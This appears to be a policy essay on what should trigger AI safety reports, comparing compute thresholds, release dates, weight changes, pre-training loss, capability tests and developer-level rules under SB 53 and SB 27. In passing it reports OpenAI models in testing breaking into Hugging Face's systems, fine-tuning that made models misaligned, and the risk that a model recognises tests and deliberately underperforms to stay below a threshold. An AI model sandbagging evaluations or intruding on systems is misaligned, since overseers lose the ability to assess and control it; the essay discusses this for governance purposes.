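Congress might settle the matter first. Newsweek points out that the draft Great American AI Act, if adopted as written, could conflict with some of the proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development. Under the related FRONTIER Act, a federal regulator would have no power to lower the threshold to 10^25 to match California.

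### Who would bear the cost?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that rules for large developers should start at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a lower threshold burdens smaller firms.

Training costs partly support Sacks. Few start-ups can afford the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but a run of 10^25 costs about a tenth as much. Some of SB 53's duties apply regardless of a developer's revenue, so under AB 1 a small firm might need a compliance lawyer for the first time.

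The word "large" in Anthropic's proposal is meant to deal with this. A law could apply the lower threshold only to companies with revenue above the limit already in SB 53. Mowshowitz rejects the idea that AB 1 favours the leading companies. He argues that its meaningful restrictions fall on frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. The technology executive Darren Kimura made this point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about OpenAI's request for monitoring during development, which OpenAI can afford but smaller competitors may not be able to. The same could be true of embedded evaluators, so AB 1's burden on small firms depends more on which duties apply to them than on the compute threshold alone.

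Exempting small firms also has a drawback, which grows as training becomes more efficient. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would fall below even the new threshold. If a strong model costs a few million dollars to train, its developer may well be a company with hardly any revenue. A revenue test would then exclude the unexpected newcomers that a compute threshold was supposed to find, and cover only companies that regulators already know about. I expect the largest developers to keep producing the most capable models for now, so a lower threshold combined with a revenue test is a reasonable compromise for a few years.

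### How many models would each line cover?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore cover a little over twice as many models. The number of companies covered would probably grow by less, because large developers each train many models.

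The newer figures are broadly compatible with the forecast but are a weak test of it. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the 10^26 line in 2027 and 200 in 2030. Steady growth between those figures would give 50 to 60 in 2028, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. For 10^25, Bertuzzi expected tens of models in 2026, which is well below 103, but the forecast is for two years later.

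Anthropic's disclosure gives a reason to distrust all of these counts. Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Kaplan's remark that they usually overestimate Claude's suggests that some models counted above 10^26 are actually below it. Epoch AI also warns that its projections probably miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because smaller models attract less notice and fewer developers document them. A count at 10^25 is therefore more likely to omit models than one at 10^26.

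Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. AB 1 would do the opposite of raising them. Good evidence supports both positions, and a single threshold can't follow both of the trends behind them. More ordinary models cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise it, but dangerous abilities also become possible below it as methods improve, which is a reason to lower it.

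Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This keeps the workload steady, at a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But the threshold would rise with every record-breaking run. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and a rival that had reached the same ability with 10^26 FLOP would no longer have to report.

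## What changes when a model is released, and can release be the trigger?

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold, fixed or moving, depends on how its developer made it. What people can do with the model also depends on who has access to it, and a release can change that immediately, without further training. California already makes a report due at release, but only for models above its compute threshold. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal scheme that also sets its timing by counting back from release, but has no compute threshold.

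### Three kinds of release

The simplest kind of release gives more people access to a model that already exists. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. The company paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI may have kept training Astra between the announcement and the release, but the model already had the ability that worried the company. The launch changed who could use it, as the launch of ChatGPT did for a much weaker model in 2022.

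A developer can also release a new version without pre-training a new base model. In February 2026, Cursor released Composer 1.5, which it made by scaling up reinforcement learning on the previous version's base model. Cursor didn't publish the total compute, so outsiders could see the release but couldn't check whether the model met a compute threshold.

Publishing a model's weights also lets other people change the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and in March Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model it had built on them.

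Most modifications attract far less notice. Meta's Llama models had more than 80,000 modified versions on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, and by September 2025 Alibaba counted more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. These totals are a poor measure of how much the models' capabilities have changed. Many entries are compressed copies that run on cheaper computers, or near-duplicates that hardly anyone downloads. The totals also exclude modified versions that people keep private.

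Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure how much outsiders could increase the models' dangerous abilities. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers simulated a capable attacker by training gpt-oss further to make it as strong as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous abilities. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

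That is reassuring about gpt-oss as of August 2025. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, in two fields, with the training methods available at the time. Anyone who has the weights can apply methods developed later.

California's reporting law, SB 53, was not yet in force, and it almost certainly wouldn't have covered gpt-oss anyway. OpenAI put the training run for the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at the chip's full rated speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, that comes to

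(2.1 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

or less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold.

### What California requires at release

SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, defines "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes selling access and publishing the weights, but not giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. That exception is sensible, since a duty to publish at that stage would discourage early testing. But people could dispute whether it covers a "preview" for selected customers, who may be testing the model and using it at the same time.

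The developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the safety document that leading companies usually publish with a model, is enough if it contains all this.

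Neither list includes training compute or the name of the base model, so a reader may not be able to tell from the report whether the developer trained a new model or retrained an old one.

For models above 10^26 operations, the law would treat the three kinds of release as follows.

| Kind of release | Recent example | When a report is due |
|---|---|---|
| More people get an existing model | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | At the first deployment, but not as the number of users grows |
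| New version on the same base | Composer 1.5, February 2026 | If the modification is substantial |
| Published weights | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | When the developer publishes them, but usually not when others modify them |

The first row leaves a gap. A company could sell a model to a few hundred businesses, publish its report, and a year later offer the same model to everyone on a free website. Far more people would then be able to misuse it, but SB 53 wouldn't require a second report.

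### What does "substantially modified" mean?

A new frontier model and a substantially modified one need the same report, so a developer gains nothing by calling a release one rather than the other. But it can avoid reporting altogether by calling a modification minor.

SB 53 doesn't define the phrase. Months of reinforcement learning that greatly improved a model's hacking would surely qualify, and correcting its spelling would not. It is harder to classify a version with the same weights that can now browse the web, or think ten times as long before answering. The law's passage on counting compute lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests that modifications are changes made by training. But the passage on reports has no such list, so a developer could argue either that adding a tool counts or that it doesn't.

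Large developers have to settle this in their published frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, doesn't set out a test. In the closest passage, OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model if, for example, further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities and so undermines the case for accepting its risks. That commitment covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act. Another passage lists the release of an updated model among the events that may prompt lighter testing.

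Californians can't use OpenAI's framework to work out which updates should come with a new report, though OpenAI could reply, perhaps correctly, that it applies one standard everywhere and publishes system cards for its intermediate versions anyway. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so nobody has to write a test for which of their updates need a new report.

The phrase is nevertheless spreading. Illinois has adopted it, and Anthropic has called for developers to update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi, 2026), describes the level of detail in developers' frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

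A usable definition would also have to specify which earlier version a model is compared with. Suppose a developer updates its model every month, and each update makes the model 5% more likely than the previous version to succeed at some dangerous task. No single update looks substantial, but after ten of them the success rate is about 1.63 times what it was (1.05^10). The developer will notice this change if it compares each version with the last one it reported on, but may never notice it if it compares each version only with the previous month's.

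### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the complaint concerns the release of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

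OpenAI's framework covers four categories of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It describes three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI is still working out its approach. The system cards for the three releases didn't assign any tiers. OpenAI instead reported results for GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which has different categories and which it uses to set its own safety policy. The Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, told Forlini that companies may choose their own rules under SB 53 but then have to follow them.

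OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices line up with particular regulations.

The wording of the newer framework gives OpenAI a partial defense. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It says it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, but doesn't expressly promise to publish them. SB 53 is stricter, because it requires large developers to summarize the assessments they make under their frameworks, including the results. If OpenAI gave Astra a tier for loss of control, that result arguably belonged in the report. If it didn't assign one, it should be able to explain why a tier wasn't appropriate or practicable.

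The complaint about hacking is largely about labels, since OpenAI published its most serious rating under another name. The complaint about loss of control is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment and on whether the model tries to game its overseers, and both bear on that risk. But neither rates the model on the scale OpenAI published in May, so outsiders can't use that scale to compare Astra with the next model.

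Fortune (2026) covered an earlier Midas Project complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that some wording in its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous, but said extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined a high hacking risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. In both disputes, OpenAI had published a safety report when it released the model, so the trigger had worked. The disputes were about what the company had promised to do and disclose. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue a developer must exceed to count as large.

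### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It told officials to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask for this decision while a model is still in development.

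If the model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen their own security. The 30 days are therefore counted back from this first limited release, which may come well before the public one. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still meet the order's terms. The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence.

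The order doesn't specify whether updates count. Since coverage depends on test results, officials could run the tests again on a retrained version, and a modified model that had become much better at hacking could qualify even if the original hadn't. That is an advantage over a compute threshold. But the order doesn't call for developers to resubmit a model they change after officials have examined it, or after it fell just short of qualifying.

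The detailed framework might answer this, but the administration has kept it private. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or where its thresholds were. The same month, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who described a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Those sources had seen no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". In September, a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know when you're making a new" frontier model. If that is accurate, each company decides for itself whether an update counts as new.

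The framework was final by August but still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders didn't know. Whether the framework is really voluntary is also disputed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary in name only.

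If Axios's sources are right, the framework leaves out open-weight models. There is a practical case for this, since strangers can modify such a model in ways its developer can't report, and many of the developers are Chinese companies that are unlikely to volunteer. But the government then doesn't get an early look at the releases that nobody can reverse.

### Is release a good trigger?

A great advantage of release over compute is that everybody can see it. When SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, the Midas Project pointed out that no transparency report had come with it and argued that the company may have broken SB 53, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Noticing the missing report required no access to the company's data centres. However, the duty to report depends on whether the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, which outsiders usually can't check.

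Dropping the compute condition would solve that problem but create a much larger one, because every release would need a report. The 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's models would each require one, and an official who spent an hour on each report would need about 85 working years to read them all. Release can set the time for reporting, but another test is needed to identify the models worth reporting on.

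The second advantage of a release trigger is that it covers tuned versions of models already above the threshold, however little compute the tuning used. This does the most to correct the weakness of rules based on training runs, which is why the missing definition of "substantially modified" matters so much.

The main weakness of using release as the trigger is timing. OpenAI knew by August that Astra had reached the company's critical level for hacking, but the transparency report wasn't due until the launch in September. The public learned earlier only because OpenAI chose to announce it. A report may also be unfinished on the day of release. OpenAI revised Astra's system card on 9 September, six days after the launch, to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and to add that seeing no failures didn't establish that the model was reliable.

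Legislators could require the report earlier, for instance 30 days before release. That would be a modest delay for a company that releases one new base model a year. But OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra within about three months, and a 30-day wait before each would have taken up most of that time. Companies would probably respond by releasing fewer versions or calling more of them minor. Requiring shorter notice for updates than for new models would reduce the problem, but someone would again have to define an update.

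A release trigger also misses models that stay inside the company. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were still in testing, so no transparency report was due. On 15 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them off, or removes them, during training and experiments. If that is correct, a model can be more dangerous before release than after. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

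SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are confidential and are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office could learn from them about a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has used. But three months is long compared with the pace of events in 2026, when OpenAI released Astra less than two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in.

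The first report on an open-weight model may also be the last. If a report turns out to be wrong, a company that sells access can add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't do any of these things to their copies. The people who modify those copies rarely have to report either, because their own training falls far below California's threshold and the EU's one-third rule.

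A report on an open-weight model is useful only if it covers what others could turn the model into, as OpenAI tried to do in its study of gpt-oss. California may not need a new law to require this from large developers whose models are above the threshold. These developers already have to assess foreseeable catastrophic risks from deployment, and SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification.

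## What else could trigger a report?

A model is often released months after it has gained a dangerous ability, and some models are never released. Companies, legislators and researchers have therefore proposed triggers that depend on what happens during development. They meant several of these to start tests or slow a company down, but the same events could also trigger a report.

### Testing again at set intervals

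The oldest of these triggers come from AI companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

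Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same result with half as many operations, a model trained with that method has twice as much effective compute as a model trained with the old method on the same number of operations.

How a developer calculates effective compute determines whether it includes gains from post-training. Between GPT-4o and o1, a developer that estimated it from the loss after pre-training would have found almost no growth and had no reason to test again. One that used PhD-level science questions instead would have found a roughly ninefold gain, by Epoch AI's estimate, enough to exceed all three companies' multiples. The three-month rules would have worked with either method.

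The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. Anthropic lengthened its fine-tuning interval to six months in October 2024, and its February 2026 rewrite introduced risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 revision has no doubling rule. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and covers existing models again if an update brings an unexpectedly large gain or a deployment change makes the earlier assessment outdated. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for another assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

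The newer OpenAI and Google wordings can cover post-training of any size, but they are somewhat circular because a company has to test a model to find out whether it has improved enough to need testing. A fixed schedule avoids this problem, and the EU's Code of Practice uses one as a backstop. But OpenAI released three notable models within about three months in 2026, so even a quarterly report could have missed a whole generation. The company policies are also voluntary, and all three companies have already rewritten theirs.

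### A separate line for post-training compute

Legislators could give later training its own threshold instead of adding its compute to that of the first run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. One, a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and separately ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. A reporting law could similarly require a report once later training passed its own threshold.

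A separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for later training would catch some important cases. DeepSeek-R1's later training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. But InstructGPT's took only 5.6 × 10^21, and the fine-tuning on insecure code that made models misaligned would fall below the threshold by a factor of about 80,000. The threshold would therefore cover large-scale reasoning training but miss light fine-tuning. SB 1047's separate threshold, which was 300 times higher, would have done much the same.

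It also requires a firm boundary between pre-training and post-training, which cumulative counting doesn't need. A company close to the reporting threshold could move more of its work into intermediate stages, like the Olmo 3 runs on selected data and long documents, and count that work as pre-training.

Verification is harder too, at least in a treaty whose members don't trust one another. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 100 such chips could perform 10^23 operations in

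10^23 / (100 × 0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

or about a month. A site that small would be a hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fall. They think inspectors could still control the chips they know about, and could track new ones because so few factories make them. In a domestic law the main problem would be companies' honesty about their own records, since regulators already know where the large developers are.

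### A change of weights

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California. One of its provisions depends on a change in a model's weights, the most direct sign of modification.

SB 27 would restrict how a developer uses a frontier model for a set period after the developer last changes the model's weights, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors. During that period, the developer may keep training the model, evaluate it, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to make material improvements in how the developer designs and trains frontier models. The bill leaves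 the length of the period blank.

The aim is to slow a feedback loop in which each new model quickly helps build the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called a similar delay a "waiting period".

SB 27's trigger, which counts from the last change to a model's weights, covers post-training better than any compute threshold. Fine-tuning on six thousand examples of insecure code would restart the reporting period, just as months of reinforcement learning would. Counting from the last change also suits reinforcement learning, which alters the weights thousands of times in a single run. Requiring a report for every change would be unworkable, but under SB 27 the period begins once training stops.

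The drawback is that the waiting period applies to all changes alike. OpenAI found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples could restore normal behaviour. Read literally, SB 27 would restart the waiting period after such a repair, so a company might delay the repair or use a filter instead. A reporting rule could reduce the problem by requiring a one-line notice after small changes and a full report after large ones, but someone would have to define "large".

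#### The exemption for smaller models

The waiting period applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues consider this one of the bill's two main weaknesses, because a company could use smaller models for its research. They think methods are probably improving fast enough that a new model below the threshold could beat the older, larger models the company was allowed to use.

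Ho and colleagues' usual estimate of progress, a sixfold gain per year, only partly supports this. At that rate, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old model trained with about 2.4 × 10^25, but matching one trained with 10^26 would take about 15 months of progress. The objection is therefore strongest if the waiting period is long, the older models are fairly small, or progress has sped up since that estimate.

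There is some evidence that it has sped up, but the exemption has a drawback either way. DeepSeek-R1 took less than half of 10^25 FLOP, so a company could retrain a model of that size every week without any waiting period. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also worry that start-ups could do research with the large developers' newest models and that the results could reach those developers.

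### Pre-training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that could replace or supplement compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text they haven't seen. The measure is the loss, calculated as

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where n is the number of tokens in the text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

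Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

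If a law used the same loss limits for reporting, the developer would report when a base model's loss fell below a set value, usually well before release. This would cover models that reach a low loss with unusually little compute. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed that a compute threshold misses such models.

The rule would need to work quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would have taken about 11 months to reduce its loss from 0.70 to 0.68 at the older rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the newer one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it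 had little held-out data to test on.

#### Kaplan's reply

A threshold based on loss wouldn't catch post-training because, as Kaplan points out, loss measures the model after pre-training and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gives his examples in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

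*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz's commentary on the data at Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5, came from post-training and reasoning. A loss trigger would therefore have produced hardly any reports while reasoning models were transforming the field. It would have become useful again only in 2026, when pre-training improved sharply.

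Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure by adjusting how they train a model to make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds by arguing that developers usually have to accept a weaker model to stay below them, and loss lacks that advantage.

Kaplan also objects that if a limit covers only pre-training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A shift towards reinforcement learning is less of a concern with a duty to report than with a ban, since a company has little reason to redesign its training just to avoid filing a document.

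The two scientists' views are closer than they sound here. Pachocki mentioned "other measurements" from the start, and Kaplan would keep loss as a measure alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

#### Comparing companies

Loss per token isn't directly comparable across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other's divides it into 1,600, its loss per token is 0.625. If a loss below 0.68 per token triggered a report, only the second company would have to file one.

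Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. Developers would still need to test their models on the same text, but OpenAI's figures are for its own private code. The shared text would also have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

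### Capability tests and indices

A rule can also require a report when a model's result on a capability test passes a set level, regardless of how the developer made the model. This catches a modification however little compute it took, because the test applies to the finished model. The federal scheme that Trump set up in June 2026 works this way for hacking ability.

The idea can extend to modifications that haven't happened yet. An early version of SB 1047, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2024, defined "hazardous capability" to include the ability to cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An ability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model or otherwise modified it after training. This would have suited open-weight models, where the first report may be the only one. But the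 definition didn't specify how much effort to assume, and almost any base model could be made dangerous with enough further training.

A single test can miss an ability that another would reveal, so a regulator might prefer an index that combines many tests. Kaplan's examples show that an index reflects reinforcement learning where loss does not. But indices are too imprecise to settle cases near a threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, that interval covers more than five months of progress. If the legal threshold were 155, the developer could reasonably argue that the model was below it, and the regulator could reasonably argue that it was above.

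An average can also hide a large gain in one dangerous ability. A model retrained for biology might become much more dangerous while its score barely changes, because biology is a small part of the index. Setting a threshold for each dangerous ability avoids this but requires many more tests.

#### Models that outgrow or recognise the tests

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger successor. A law that named a particular benchmark would soon need amending, so legislators would have to let an agency choose and replace the benchmarks.

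A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as models improve. A model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test could stay below a reporting threshold while still being able to hack. Evaluators can fine-tune the model to do its best, or look for signs of the ability in its ordinary work, but both require much deeper access than a chat window provides.

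Evaluators may also underestimate a fully cooperative model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's launch, criticises the limited access that Anthropic apparently gave the British government's testers. Outside testers with limited access might miss a dangerous ability that users later find, because users have much more time and can use techniques invented after the launch. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, which is another reason for the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggest.

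A reporting rule based on capability tests still needs a schedule, a compute threshold or a release date to determine when testing happens. A rule that requires a report when a model scores above 70%, for example, has no effect until somebody tests the model.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Many of the difficulties so far come from deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed avoiding this by regulating companies based on their own characteristics, such as spending more than about $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would apply to how a company develops AI in general, so it couldn't escape them by making a model with less compute or calling an update minor.

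A company in this position would report at regular intervals on whatever it had trained. These reports would automatically cover post-training and models used only internally. Regulators supervise banks in a similar way, since a bank's duties don't start over with each loan.

SB 27 combines this idea with a compute threshold. A "very large frontier developer" must have spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues warn that only spending on models above that compute threshold would count toward the $1 billion. A company that did most of its research with smaller models might therefore avoid the duties easily, which is the weakness that a rule about developers is supposed to remove.

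#### Reports on how compute is used

SB 27 would require covered developers to report monthly on how they divide their computing between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The reports would also include the capabilities of the company's frontier models and surveys asking employees how much AI speeds up their work. The bill would also cap the share of computing that goes into frontier research.

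Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such accounts might work.

1. The company logs every job on its processors, with its owner, the type of chip, the hours used and details such as the code or the model involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and classifies each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. Software does some of the classification and people do the rest.
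3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that it classified as having nothing to do with capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the records.

In one invented example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that look for misuse. Another 7% is idle, and the last 2% serves customers whose conversations the company uses in training.

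Generating answers during reinforcement learning would count as capabilities work, so these accounts include compute that a developer using the 6ND formula could easily leave out. But the categories are based on the purpose of the work, not the stage of training. If a company doubled its reinforcement learning compute and cut its pre-training compute by the same amount, the capabilities share would stay at 64% and the public would see no change. A regulator interested in post-training would need to ask for a further breakdown, which the company could probably produce from its logs.

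Companies could misclassify work or move it to outside suppliers. Dean and Larsen think their basic method couldn't withstand a determined effort to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. SB 27 wouldn't require independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after its cap is due to start. Lifland and colleagues note that until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself. Each developer could also choose how to measure its operations, and would prefer the method that gave the lowest research share.

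#### What a company will disclose

Some companies have begun to report voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

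The public might still not see much of the important evidence, as an earlier outside assessment shows. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors. That concern is real, and it applies to most useful facts about post-training. Confidential reports to a government would avoid it, provided officials had the expertise to understand them.

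A spending test, like the revenue test in SB 53, would miss a small lab that trains one very strong model or fine-tunes someone else's. A rule about developers would therefore fit better alongside a rule about models than in place of one.

### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

These alternatives generally require more work than adding up compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, defends compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. Its argument is mainly about cost. Without such a filter, every developer would have to run expensive tests for dangerous abilities, even start-ups whose models almost certainly have none. Only large companies could afford this, so a rule meant to be more accurate could strengthen the companies it was aimed at. The article also rejects using the number of users instead,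 because regulators would learn it too late.

Later models have weakened this argument, which relied partly on the observation that the most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 contradicts that observation if GPT-4.5 was the larger run, as its lower loss and reputation as a bigger model suggest, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26 FLOP. Transformer anticipated this problem when it discussed o1. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or adding a clause for models that perform as well as those above the threshold, though it admitted that the clause would be "a bit of a fudge".

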